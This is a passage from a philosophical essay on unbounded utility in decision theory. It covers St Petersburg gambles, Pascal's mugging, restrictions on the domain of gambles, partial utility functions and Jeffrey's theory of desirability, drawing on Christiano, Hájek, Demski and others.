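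Lin violates a principle that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if we divide the possibilities into separate cases, each with a positive probability, and one option is at least as good as another in every case and better in some, then that option is better overall. There may be infinitely many cases, as long as we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lin prefers ticket B given any particular result for ticket A, and prefers ticket A given any particular result for ticket B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

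The version with finitely many cases is equivalent to a central principle of the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice. Its defenders point out that people who violate it choose strategies that are certain to turn out worse than others, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of better-informed friends who share their goals. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons apply equally to infinitely many cases. They add that such cases are ordinary, because before you look out of the window, you have no finite list of everything you might see.

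Some philosophers reply that rationality governs only what a person does at a single moment, so someone may make a series of choices that ends badly without being irrational. This reply would excuse Lin, but it would also excuse people who break Savage's finite principle in the same way. It therefore gives no reason to accept that principle and reject its extension.

Ranking St Petersburg gambles also conflicts with the idea that an agent should care only about a gamble's payoffs and their probabilities. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extend Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent preferences to unbounded quantities. They show that an agent who values a St Petersburg gamble above every finite sum can't always be indifferent between gambles that offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

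Three tickets illustrate the problem. Ticket X is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket, and an extra coin flip determines what tickets Y and Z pay. On heads, Y pays $2 and Z pays twice as much as X. On tails, Z pays $2 and Y pays twice as much as X. Each of the three tickets gives a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4 and so on. Yet Y and Z together always pay $2 more than two copies of X, so an agent who regards the three tickets as interchangeable must regard the extra $2 as worthless.

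Russell and Isaacs keep the gamble in the domain and ask what preferences would look like if the countable principle held for all gambles whose outcomes can be numbered. If the agent can compare any two such gambles and has transitive preferences, the principle holds if and only if the agent satisfies the finite version and there is no endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline.

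This doesn't rule out infinite value. Someone might think a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, and so prefer any increase in the chance of the aquarium to any increase in the chance of the park. If the only possible outcomes are those two outings and staying at home, she satisfies both conditions. Lin doesn't satisfy both, because her dollars can keep doubling in value forever.

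Russell and Isaacs are uneasy about where this leads. They discuss a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance, however small, of living longer, provided it came with enough extra years. His preferences seem reasonable to them, but he can get into the same trouble as Lin, and they write that "we're not sure what to think." Methuselah would also pay Bostrom's mugger for a promise of enough extra years, so anyone who wants to defend his preferences has a reason to look for a smaller domain.

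### Two smaller domains

Readers of Christiano's proof suggested two ways to restrict the domain of gambles. The simpler one admits only gambles with finite support, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, so every expected utility is a finite sum. The agent can still recognise infinitely many outcomes, with no best one among them. G and the St Petersburg gamble have no value because they aren't in the domain.

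With finite support, the information can be worth Lin's trip. Suppose both tickets pay nothing unless heads comes up within 200 flips. Each is then worth $200 to her. After hearing the result of coin B, she will exchange her ticket if B pays more than $100. This happens about one time in 64, when the first heads comes between the seventh flip and the 200th. The payoffs in those cases can be so large that the trip leaves her about $142 better off on average, after the fare.

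The other domain can include gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but only if utility is integrable (its mean absolute value is finite). One commenter gave the example of an environment that produces a random sequence of 1s and 0s, each equally likely. The agent's utility is the number of 1s before the first 0. There is no longest possible run, so utility has no upper limit. But a run of n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the expected utility is

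0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/16 + … = 1

The absolute value matters because it excludes the Pasadena game, which would seem to have a finite expectation if we added its probability-weighted payoffs in the order of the flips.

Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) gives a formal theory for domains of this kind. It extends several classical theorems that derive expected utility from an agent's preferences, using a condition called truncation-continuity to pass from finite cases to infinite ones. Utility no longer has to be bounded, and the theory can include normal distributions and any others with a finite mean.

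Both domains are closed under finite mixtures. If the agent can value gambles A and B, it can also value a gamble that gives A with some probability and B otherwise. A mixture of a gamble over five outcomes and one over eight has at most thirteen outcomes. If the mean absolute utility is 10 under A and 30 under B, it is 20 under an even mixture. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility needs this kind of closure because its axioms compare mixtures of gambles.

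Neither domain is closed under countable mixtures, which can combine infinitely many gambles. Guaranteed payoffs of 0 days, 1 day, 3 days, 9 days and so on all have finite values, but mixing them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on gives G, which is in neither domain. Christiano's proof therefore does not apply, since it compares G with an improved version of itself. The agent can still use dominance for finite mixtures and for infinite mixtures that stay inside the domain.

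Integrability is awkward because it depends on both beliefs and values. Suppose an agent thinks that the probability of exactly N extra days is proportional to 1/N³. If it values days in proportion to their number, its utility is integrable. If it came to value N days at N², its utility would no longer be integrable, even though its evidence had not changed. It would have to revise its beliefs to suit its new values or accept that it could no longer assign values to its options. An agent with a complexity prior is even more constrained, since de Blanc's theorem shows that no computable utility function is both unbounded and integrable under such a prior.

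### Whether our uncertainty fits

Christiano agreed that someone could reject his assumption that preferences extend to all gambles. But he thought our uncertainty about the universe might already resemble a St Petersburg gamble, at least for people who care about the number of happy lives. If so, excluding such gambles would also exclude the choices we actually face.

He roughly estimated at least a 5% chance that an extraordinarily long-lived civilisation could survive while using up almost none of the universe's usable energy, which he thought would multiply the number of happy lives by much more than 10¹⁰⁰. He put the chance that our universe is vastly larger than the part we can reach, and contains many other civilisations, at perhaps 20%. There might be another 5% chance that every possible set of physical constants occurs somewhere. These possibilities can be combined, and each increases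 the number of lives by far more than it lowers the probability. He also thought that universes with 3^^^3 people seemed only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own, and he would find it very surprising if everyone had to give them a probability of at most 1/3^^^3.

His main opponent in the discussion was unconvinced. If we can't affect distant parts of the universe, he replied, their inhabitants shouldn't influence our choices. A civilisation that used almost no energy would also have to correct errors in its computations, which might limit how long it could last.

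An expectation can't diverge if the list of possibilities is finite, however enormous they are. Christiano therefore needs the list to continue for ever, with probabilities that never start falling fast enough to offset the growing populations. His examples make it hard to see where the list would stop, but they don't prove that it has no end. An agent who relies on integrability has to claim that the probabilities of larger universes do eventually fall fast enough.

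Finite support is harder to reconcile with ordinary beliefs. One commenter suggested that physics might provide it. If a region of space and time can contain only so much information, and we can affect only a finite region before the universe runs down, there may be only finitely many possible outcomes. But a finite set of outcomes has a best and a worst, so utility would be bounded.

The agent might instead recognise infinitely many outcomes but consider only finitely many in each decision. Christiano asked how this would apply to his parents' decisions about how to raise him. Those decisions affected how he would behave in any of the infinitely many situations he might later face, so they seem to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

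A defender of finite support answered that our brains can consider only a limited number of outcomes at a time, but he conceded that someone who can always think of another possible universe has something more like an endless sequence of finite gambles than a single one. The expected utilities of these gambles may never converge. Suppose the agent works through the gamble with outcomes 1, −2, 7, −14 and so on, counting the outcomes it hasn't reached as 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 days after one outcome, 0 after two, 0.875 after three and 0 again after four. After sixty outcomes, the remaining ones have a total probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁸, but considering the next one would still change the expected utility by almost a day.

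Christiano also objected that an agent with a smaller domain has no preferences about the excluded gambles, even in thought experiments. Suppose your intuitions tell you that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Learning that B can never happen would remove the practical problem, but you would still have a reason to distrust those intuitions. Christiano felt the same about the intuition that we should accept a 1% risk to double the size of the world, and thought we should trust it less in real cases if it leads to contradictions in imaginary ones.

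His opponent accepted that it would be suspicious if our reasoning broke down in a perfectly lawful scenario. He hoped that someone would eventually explain why the St Petersburg gamble isn't such a scenario, but he had no explanation himself. Without one, the restriction leaves some easy-looking questions unanswered. For example, an agent who assigns no value to G can't use expected utility to prefer G plus an extra day to G alone.

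Christiano preferred to give up unbounded utilities. He recommended that anyone unwilling to do that stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and look for another way to describe preferences over uncertain states of affairs, a more drastic step than either restriction.

### Testing the restrictions on the mugger

Bostrom's mugger offers a much simpler gamble than any of these, with only two outcomes and a finite mean. It therefore belongs to both domains, and paying still has an expected surplus of 99 Utils. If the mugger offered 3^^^^3 days at the same odds, the mean would be enormously larger but still finite.

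A defender of finite support might apply the restriction to everything Pascal believes at a given time. There would then be a largest payoff that he considers possible, and he would give any larger promise a probability of zero, which ordinary updating could never raise. If he instead gave the larger payoff a positive probability on hearing the promise, the mugger could exploit that probability as before. The mugger could also promise the largest payoff that Pascal already considers possible, even if he thinks it improbable.

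Integrability gives Pascal a better defence because it limits how probable large payoffs can be. Let M be his mean absolute utility, and P the probability that his utility will be u or more. Those outcomes contribute at least P × u to M, so

P ≤ M/u

By Markov's inequality, if M is 10,000 Utils, the probability of reaching 10¹⁸ Utils is at most 10⁻¹⁴, and the probability of reaching 3^^^^3 is at most 10,000/3^^^^3. Because M is finite, the total contribution of all outcomes above u also shrinks towards zero as u grows. So all the payoffs above some size are together worth less than the wallet.

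Integrability alone is not enough to get rid of Pascal's mugging, although one forum commenter claimed it is. As long as Pascal's probabilities stay as they were before he met the mugger, integrability keeps a payoff's contribution to expected value from exceeding some bound M, however large the payoff. But the wallet is worth only 1 Util, so M would have to be no more than 1 to guarantee that no promise could justify handing it over.

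For an ordinary person it is much larger. Utility has no natural zero, so Pascal may choose whichever zero makes M smallest. Suppose he is equally likely to have 5,000 or 25,000 happy days left. If he sets zero at the midpoint, his utility will be 10,000 Utils above or below it, and no other zero gives a smaller M.

The bound also becomes weaker once the mugger speaks. Let q be the probability that Pascal gave, beforehand, to hearing this particular statement. Some part of M comes from the possibilities in which he hears it. When he does, he rules out the others and divides that part by q to get his new mean absolute utility. The part can't exceed M, so

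new mean absolute utility ≤ M/q

This is still finite, so his utility remains integrable. But a surprising statement can raise the limit enormously. If Pascal thought he had a one-in-a-trillion chance of meeting someone who would make this exact promise, and M was 10,000, the limit rises to 10¹⁶ Utils. His credence in getting 10¹⁸ days may now be as high as

M/(q × u) = 10⁴/(10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸) = 1/100

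The credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in Bostrom's dialogue is far below that, and it already justifies paying.

The offers can even keep improving without limit. Suppose Pascal will hear exactly one promise from an infinite numbered list. He hears promise n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and once he has heard it, it is worth 1.5ⁿ Utils. Before he hears anything, promise n contributes 1/2ⁿ × 1.5ⁿ, or 0.75ⁿ, to his expected utility, and the whole list contributes only 3 Utils. Yet promise 12 is worth almost 130 Utils once the mugger makes it, and promise 100 is worth about 4 × 10¹⁷.

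The commenter is right about one part of Bostrom's dialogue. If Pascal's utility were integrable, he couldn't safely give the same credence to every promise. The probability that he will hear a man promise 3^^^^3 days is surely far greater than 1/3^^^^3, so his credence that such a man would deliver must be minute. Integrability doesn't explain why the evidence supports so low a credence, and the mugger could still make the smaller offer of 10¹⁸ days.

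If finite mixtures of gambles that have values must also have values, it is difficult to exclude the mugger's offer by restricting gambles alone. If Pascal can value 10¹⁸ extra happy days for certain, and can also value carrying on without them, he must be able to value a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the first and the remaining chance of the second. To leave the offer without a value, he would have to drop this requirement even for two-outcome gambles, or leave 10¹⁸ extra happy days without a value even when they are certain.

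## Leaving some outcomes without a value

If Pascal denies that 10¹⁸ extra happy days have a defined utility, then any gamble that might lead to them, however simple, has no defined expected utility.

### A utility function with gaps

A partial utility function u assigns a real number to each outcome in its domain D and no number to the others, which are called out-of-domain outcomes. A gamble has an expected utility only if all its outcomes with positive probability are in D.

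Suppose Pascal's domain stops at gains of 100,000 happy days, or about 274 years. Let carrying on as before, with his wallet, have a utility of 0, so that losing the wallet for nothing has a utility of −1. The expected utility of paying should then be

10⁻¹⁶ × u(10¹⁸ happy days, no wallet) + (1 − 10⁻¹⁶) × (−1)

The second term is almost exactly −1. The first is undefined, because the payoff has no utility to multiply by 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal can't drop the first term just because 10⁻¹⁶ is tiny, since that amounts to giving the payoff a utility of 0, which would make 10¹⁸ happy days without the wallet exactly as good as carrying on with it.

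The strongest blocking claim is that the mugger can't calculate the expected utility his argument needs. Within the utility function's domain, each extra day can still add the same utility. But if every larger payoff is also outside the domain, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Even proving his powers wouldn't help, because an undefined utility can't be multiplied by 1/2 any more than by 10⁻¹⁶. A ceiling on utility offers less protection. If Pascal's utility levelled off at a million Utils, the mugger would only have to raise Pascal's credence above about one in a million.

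This strength is also a weakness when the payoff is likely. If Pascal has watched the mugger perform several miracles, he might now think the mugger is as likely as not to deliver. Paying ten livres for an even chance of 10¹⁸ happy days looks like an excellent bargain, but its expected utility is still undefined, so Pascal can't use expected utility to justify paying.

A completion of u is a full utility function that agrees with u everywhere in D. If a completion gives the payoff 10¹⁸ Utils, paying has a surplus of 99. If it gives the payoff 10¹⁵, paying loses 0.9. The break-even value is about 10¹⁶. All these completions fit the partial function equally well, and how Pascal should choose when they disagree is a further question. But he first needs a reason to leave the payoff without a value, other than disliking the mugger's conclusion. The reason could be that his preferences are incomplete,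 that he trusts his values only in familiar cases, or that utilities don't exist for processes that never end.

### Incomplete preferences

The standard way to find the utility of a good outcome in decision theory is to look for the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between one extra happy day for certain and a chance p of the outcome, with no extra days otherwise. If one extra day is worth 1, the outcome is worth 1/p. For 100 days, an agent who values days equally will give p = 1/100. For 10¹⁸ days, p should be 10⁻¹⁸, which is about the chance of correctly guessing a second picked at random from 32 billion years.

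Pascal may have no preferences at such odds. Suppose he would give up the certain day for a chance of 1/1,000 or better at the payoff, would keep the day if the chance were 10⁻²⁰ or worse, and has no settled preference in between. We can then infer only that the payoff is worth between 1,000 and 10²⁰ Utils, so the surplus from paying the mugger is between about −1 and 9,999.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If Pascal were indifferent between paying and refusing, adding one coin to either option would make him prefer that option. If his preferences are incomplete, adding the coin can still leave him without a preference.

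Some decision theorists require rational preferences to be complete, but it isn't obvious why. Hájek, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, considers transitivity a fairly clear demand of rationality but finds completeness less compelling. Completeness and some other standard axioms seem to him to be there to make the mathematics work, by ensuring that utilities are well-behaved real numbers. Hájek also recounts that Jeffrey thought human opinions are usually imprecise, and represented them by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. We could represent Pascal's preferences by a set of completions in the same way.

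However, incompleteness gives Pascal a range of values for the payoff, and that range has a lower end. He surely prefers 10¹⁸ happy days to 100,000, so every acceptable completion gives them more than 100,000 Utils. This doesn't commit him to paying, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 100,000 Utils is far less than the value of the wallet. But the lower end must stay below about 10¹⁶ Utils however much the mugger promises, or paying will have the higher expected utility on every acceptable completion.

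The Pascal of Bostrom's dialogue can't use this defence unless he retracts what he told the mugger, that every additional day adds the same utility without limit. Anyone who means that assigns a definite utility to 10¹⁸ days. The defence is available only to people whose preferences really are incomplete, and it gives others no reason to make theirs incomplete.

Leaving a payoff without a numerical utility does not always protect Pascal from the mugger. Suppose he would give up a day for any positive chance of the payoff. No real number is then large enough to be the payoff's utility, so it has none. But he still prefers to pay at any odds, and the mugger could rob him with a much less generous promise.

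### Values learned from familiar cases

Pascal has lived through thousands of happy days, but 10¹⁸ days would last 2.7 quadrillion years, about 200,000 times the age of the universe. When he says that every day adds the same utility, he is extending a pattern from human lifetimes to something vastly longer. He might decide that his values apply only to the range of cases he formed them in, as a kitchen scale gives weights only up to a few kilograms.

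His experience certainly leaves a lot open. Compare two utility functions for n extra happy days:

u₁(n) = n and u₂(n) = n/(1 + n/10¹⁵)

For 30,000 days, u₁ and u₂ differ by about a millionth of a Util, the value of less than a tenth of a second of happiness. No choice between human lifespans could reveal which function Pascal has. For 10¹⁸ days, u₁ gives 10¹⁸ Utils and u₂ gives just under 10¹⁵. Pascal should pay the mugger if his function is u₁ and refuse if it is u₂.

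This shows that ordinary choices don't determine a value for the payoff. It doesn't show that there is no value, and Pascal needs the stronger conclusion. Suppose he has one of the two functions and isn't sure which. If he gives a credence of 2% to u₁ and weighs the results accordingly, his expected surplus from paying is

0.02 × 99 + 0.98 × (−0.9) ≈ 1.1 Utils

So Pascal should hand over the wallet, even though he is almost certain that the payoff isn't worth it. If his credence in u₁ were lower, a larger promise would have the same effect, because u₁ has no upper limit and u₂ never exceeds 10¹⁵. Pascal can therefore still be mugged if he is unsure how valuable the payoff is. To avoid this, he has to claim that beyond the familiar range there is no fact about a payoff's value for him to be unsure about.

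*The reverse Goodhart problem* illustrates the difference with an agent that maximises a proxy, a measure that stands in for its true goal. A good proxy roughly agrees with the true goal in familiar circumstances. Elsewhere the two may diverge, but the true goal still has a value there, and only the proxy has become unreliable. The post adds that, contrary to a common assumption, pushing a proxy hard need not eventually lead to worse outcomes by the true goal. If Pascal's rule of one Util per day is a proxy for what he really cares about, it might overstate or understate the value of 10¹⁸ days, so distrust of the rule alone gives him no reason to refuse.

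A commenter on Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) thought it very easy to say "I have unbounded utility" without the words having any connection to how one makes decisions. If Pascal's remark about happy days was of that kind, he was saying something he found attractive rather than reporting a preference, and the mugger would have no value to multiply by a probability. But another commenter quoted a writer who loves life "without limit or upper bound" and insists that his utility function is not up for grabs. Someone who has reflected on long lives and still feels that way can reasonably say that his values do extend to 10¹⁸ days.

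Decision theorists sometimes define utility only where they need it. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a principle for how beliefs about causes should constrain utilities. He starts from a list of variables, such as whether a patient takes a medicine and whether she has a headache. The utility function may cover only the combinations of variables that matter to a particular decision.

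This kind of gap won't stop the mugger. Once a variable is in Vassend's domain, each of its possible values has a utility, so if the variable is the number of extra happy days, 10¹⁸ has a utility along with 10 and 100. Pascal could leave the variable out, but then he couldn't value ten more days either. Vassend also expects agents to fill gaps when they turn out to matter. For example, someone who thinks orange juice and her medicine don't affect each other can value them separately. If she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect, she should add the side effect to her variables and extend her utility function to cover it. By the same reasoning, if the mugger credibly promised 10¹⁸ days, Pascal should work out what they are worth.

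If an agent left every unfamiliar outcome without a value, too many ordinary outcomes would have none. People decide whether to emigrate or have a first child without having done anything like it before. The defence therefore needs a reason why an outcome's size, in particular, would leave it without a value.

### Processes that never end

Some outcomes have no defined utility for a mathematical reason. Suppose each happy day in a life adds 1 to a running total, each miserable day subtracts 1, and the value of the life is the limit of that total. If happy and miserable days alternate forever, the total has no limit, like that of the Alternating St Petersburg Game. If every day is happy and the life never ends, the total grows past every finite number, so it has no finite limit.

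Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gives an example in which the difficulty lies in computing the utility. An agent can press a button on any day. It gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as a string of digits, with 0 for each day it waits and 1 for the day it presses the button. A program can read the string and print 10 when it finds a 1. But if the 0s go on forever, the program never finishes reading, so it never prints −10.

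Demski concludes that no program can compute this utility function. We could also treat the program itself as the agent's utility function, which would then be partial, undefined only for the endless string of 0s. Similarly, a program that counts happy days until the first day that isn't happy gives a number to every finite run of happy days but never finishes counting an endless one.

A program of this kind can't have unbounded utilities without such a gap. If it stops on every endless string of 0s and 1s, it never reads past some fixed number of digits. (Otherwise we could follow ever longer unfinished readings to build an endless string on which it never stops.) Only finitely many strings have that length, so the program has finitely many possible answers, and one of them is the largest. This would explain why Demski counts the St Petersburg paradox among the puzzles that disappear if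 utility must be computable for every possible world.

None of this affects the mugger's offer, because the 10¹⁸ happy days he promises eventually end. The running total stops at 10¹⁸, and the counting program prints that number after reading one more digit. The same is true of 3^^^^3 days, although no physical computer could finish the count. Every finite payoff stays in the domain, so the payoffs still have no upper limit, and paying him still has an expected surplus of 99 Utils.

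One commenter on Christiano's post proposed giving each piece of value a date and limiting the size of each piece. An endless sequence of pieces could then be acceptable even if its total diverged. The limit would exclude a single benefit worth 10¹⁸ Utils, but the mugger could instead promise one happy day after another, each well within the limit.

### Valuing events instead of outcomes

Jeffrey's theory of decision doesn't begin with complete outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision*, he assigns value, which he calls desirability, to events such as "it rains tomorrow" or "the mugger delivers". The mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to develop the theory's axioms. If events A and B can't both happen, the desirability of getting one or the other is an average weighted by their probabilities:

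des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the probability that the walker leaves her umbrella at home is 1/2, and the chance of rain is 0.6 whether or not she leaves it. Getting wet has a desirability of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a desirability of 10. The probability that she leaves it and gets wet is 0.3, and the probability that she leaves it and stays dry is 0.2. The desirability of leaving it is therefore (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 4, the same as its expected utility.

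If A and B both have a probability of zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The theory therefore leaves the desirability of zero-probability events undefined, but it still assigns a value to events that are merely unlikely. Vassend notes that this approach defines utility on a full algebra of propositions, so if it covers two events, A and B, it also covers "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". According to Hájek, the theory's axioms also guarantee that no event with a positive probability has infinite value.

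Pascal thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will deliver if he pays. As long as there is some chance that he will pay, "Pascal pays and the mugger delivers" has a positive probability, and so it has a finite desirability, v. Averaging it with the case in which he pays and gets nothing, we find

des(Pascal pays) = 10⁻¹⁶ × v + (1 − 10⁻¹⁶) × (−1)

The blocking claim was supposed to prevent this calculation. If v is 10¹⁸, paying is worth 99 Utils again. The axioms don't require v to be so large, and Pascal could consistently set it at 10¹⁵ and refuse. But he would then be refusing because the payoff isn't valuable enough at those odds, and he could no longer claim that it has no defined value.

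The formula can also be solved for v, the value of the payoff, so if Pascal can value both paying the mugger and simply losing his wallet, he has already put a value on the payoff. Suppose he can't think of a value for 10¹⁸ happy days, but judges that paying is slightly less bad than losing the wallet, at −0.9 instead of −1. The formula then gives a v of about 10¹⁵.

If he leaves the payoff without a defined value, he must therefore leave paying without one too. By the same formula, ordinary events such as rain tomorrow also have no defined value, since he can't rule out meeting an Operator in the rain.

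Demski recommends valuing events for reasons unrelated to the mugging. He argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent assigns a computable number to every complete physical configuration of the universe. In Jeffrey's approach, a complete world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it, and no such event has to exist. An agent can value tables, chairs and people without first working out what they are at the level of quarks. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function over whole worlds, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about particular propositions.

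His button shows how this can work. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second day and so on. The value of its situation is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the value to −3.3. After a second day without a press, the figures are 1/5 and −6. By updating this probability, the agent can see that it would do better to press the button now, without having to examine an endless string of 0s.

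So even if complete worlds lack values that a program can compute, events may still have such values. This makes things harder for Pascal, because on Jeffrey's approach the event that the mugger delivers can have a value even if Pascal is right that he can't evaluate a complete history of 2.7 quadrillion years.

A reviewer of Demski's post doubted that this works as easily as the example suggests. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random at the start, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button will ever be pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. An agent therefore could not work out the value of its situation. The value still exists, though, and the agent can find lower bounds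 for it by running more and more programs and counting those that halt. If the mugger's payoff depended on such a process, he would need only a high enough lower bound.

The reviewer also thought that valuing events was at best part of a theory, because a full account would have to specify the language in which the agent describes its events and how observations change their values. Demski later agreed that he had set up a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration. One can value events without wanting uncomputable utilities, and one can hold the reductive view without insisting that utilities be computable.

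### Jeffrey on the St Petersburg gamble

Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow infinite desirabilities, so he argued that a St Petersburg gamble is either illusory or has a finite value. He called anyone who offers the gamble a liar, and he also imagined the United States Treasury printing money to pay the largest prizes. The resulting inflation would reduce the value of each extra dollar, probably by enough to make the gamble's desirability finite. He said much the same about prizes that money can't buy, such as 2ⁿ more years of life in good health.

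Hájek examines this answer first in terms of probability, then desirability, and then both together. Jeffrey's theory depends on the agent's opinions, not on how much money any bank actually has, so even the slightest credence in the offer brings the paradox back. Jeffrey could require a credence of exactly zero, but he had argued throughout his career that a rational person doesn't need to be certain of anything outside logic and mathematics. It would be odd to make the non-existence of St Petersburg games the first exception.

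A ceiling on desirability would also work, but it raises a problem specific to Jeffrey's theory. The theory derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, and those probabilities are unique only if desirability has no limit in either direction. If rationality required such a limit, no rational agent could have precise probabilities, at least as the theory represents them. Hájek considers that implausible.

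Hájek thinks Jeffrey had in mind a joint constraint on probabilities and payoffs, under which an agent gives a gamble positive probability only if its payoffs don't grow in the St Petersburg way. This keeps every desirability finite, but Hájek finds it strange that someone's beliefs about a coin should depend on the prizes. The chance of a first heads on the hundredth flip is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a person who knows this should presumably believe it to that degree, whatever the house has promised to pay. She could instead doubt that the house would honour so large a debt, but the probability calculus doesn't require her to.

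Jeffrey's constraint, even if we accept it, doesn't exclude the mugger's offer. An event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and a desirability of 10¹⁸ satisfies it because both numbers are finite. The happy days the mugger offers are much like Jeffrey's years of healthy life, and the mugger would accept Jeffrey's conclusion that such a gamble has a finite value.

Hájek suggests a defence of the axioms that rule out infinite values. Suppose an agent values some prize as highly as a St Petersburg gamble, so that a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize is worth as much to the agent as the prize itself. The agent would pay a million dollars for either one. The seller could keep lowering the probability and the agent would still pay, even when almost certain to lose the money and get nothing. Hájek regards this as a kind of incoherence, similar in spirit to accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose.

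Pascal doesn't make this mistake. If the probability of receiving the mugger's 10¹⁸ days fell from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹, the offer would be worth a tenth of a Util, and Pascal would keep his wallet. An agent with incomplete preferences needn't make it either, since someone can prefer a prize to a small chance of it without assigning the prize a numerical value. The argument therefore counts against infinite values, but it doesn't show that preferences must be complete.

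## Choosing between options that are partly without a value

Even if 10¹⁸ happy days have no defined utility, Pascal still has to decide whether to hand over his wallet. To apply expected utility theory, he would have to compare the expected utilities of both options, but at least one is undefined. He needs a further rule for options where only some possible outcomes have a defined utility.

Such rules are easier to compare if we move the zero of the scale, so that losing the wallet for nothing is worth 0 and keeping it is worth 1. Pascal then gets 1 if he refuses. If he pays, he gets 0, except for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of an out-of-domain outcome. With a threat like Yudkowsky's, the out-of-domain outcome can follow from refusing instead. Paying gives Pascal 0, and refusing gives him 1, except for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a harm too vast for his domain.

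A rule that deals with muggers should also produce sensible choices in other cases. Suppose Pascal can choose between a certain 9 and a gamble with a 10% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 90% chance of an out-of-domain outcome. He has no idea whether the out-of-domain outcome is good or bad. Most people would take the 9, or at least want to know more.

### When one gap spoils every option

Under the strictest rule, an option has no defined value if even one of its possible outcomes has no defined utility. Refusing then has no defined value, just like paying, because Pascal can't rule out another Operator who rewards people for keeping their wallets. The options facing the walker with the umbrella also have no defined value under this rule.

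Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face this difficulty too. They ask how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is true. One popular answer is to rate each option under every theory and add up its ratings, weighted by her credence in each theory. MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, showed how nihilism threatens this approach. If nihilism is true, no option has any moral value, not even zero. So if she has any credence in nihilism, however small, the weighted sum is missing a term and has no value. Theories on which some goods are incomparable cause the same problem.

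Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* reaches a similar result from undefined sums. Some moral views rank options by the expected total value in the world. If the possible totals for humanity's future are distributed like the payoffs of the Pasadena game, these views imply that no real option is ever better than another. Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution.

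So the strict rule does block the mugger's calculation, but only by blocking every other calculation as well.

### Ignoring the gap

Pascal could instead ignore out-of-domain outcomes and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Paying is then worth exactly 0 and refusing is worth 1, so he keeps his wallet. He also keeps it when the mugger threatens him. The walker again compares 5 with 4.

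Leaving out the part of an option that has no defined value resembles something people do all the time. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, starts from the common-sense intuition that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about, and develops two decision rules that capture it. The agents in the paper are clueless because they can't find non-arbitrary probabilities for the far future. Pascal has a probability for the enormous payoff but no utility, and the temptation to leave the payoff out is much the same.

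Rescaling goes badly wrong when the gap is large. In the 90% example, the only outcome with a utility is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.1, so the option's value is

(0.1 × 10)/0.1 = 10

Pascal therefore prefers this option to a guaranteed 9. He would still prefer it if the chance of an out-of-domain outcome were 99.9999%. The rule also gives him a reason to replace low-valued outcomes with ones he can't evaluate. An even chance of 10 or 5 is worth 7.5 to him. Replacing the 5 with such an outcome would raise the option's value to 10, although the new outcome might be a catastrophe.

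He could avoid these results by restricting the rule to gaps with a tiny probability. But then he would be refusing the mugger because the payoff is improbable, and its lack of a value would hardly matter.

Another way to ignore gaps is to compare two options case by case and count a case as neutral whenever the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) show in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that this leads to preferences that form a cycle. In an example adapted from theirs, let B be an out-of-domain outcome that Pascal can't rank against either keeping his wallet or losing it. He has three options, and there are three equally likely cases.

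| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Keeps wallet | B | Loses wallet |
| Green | Loses wallet | Keeps wallet | B |
| Blue | B | Loses wallet | Keeps wallet |

Pascal has a preference between red and green only in case 1, where red is better. He has a preference between green and blue only in case 2, where green is better, and between blue and red only in case 3, where blue is better. So he prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red.

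Jacob Ross argued that a rational person may act as if nihilism were false, and MacAskill objects that the principle behind this argument also produces cycles. Rescaling doesn't, because it gives each option a single number (1/2 for all three colours), and numbers can't be ranked in a cycle. But rescaling shares the other defect of comparing case by case, which also favours the risky option in the 90% example because the only case that counts is the one in which 10 beats 9.

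### Filling the gap with a fixed number

If Pascal gives every out-of-domain outcome the same default number, d, each option has an expected utility again. Paying is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × d, which is less than 1 as long as d is below 10¹⁶. With a default of 0, he refuses the promise because 0 is less than 1, and refuses to give in to the threat for the same reason. In the 90% example, the option with the out-of-domain outcome is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so he takes the option worth 9.

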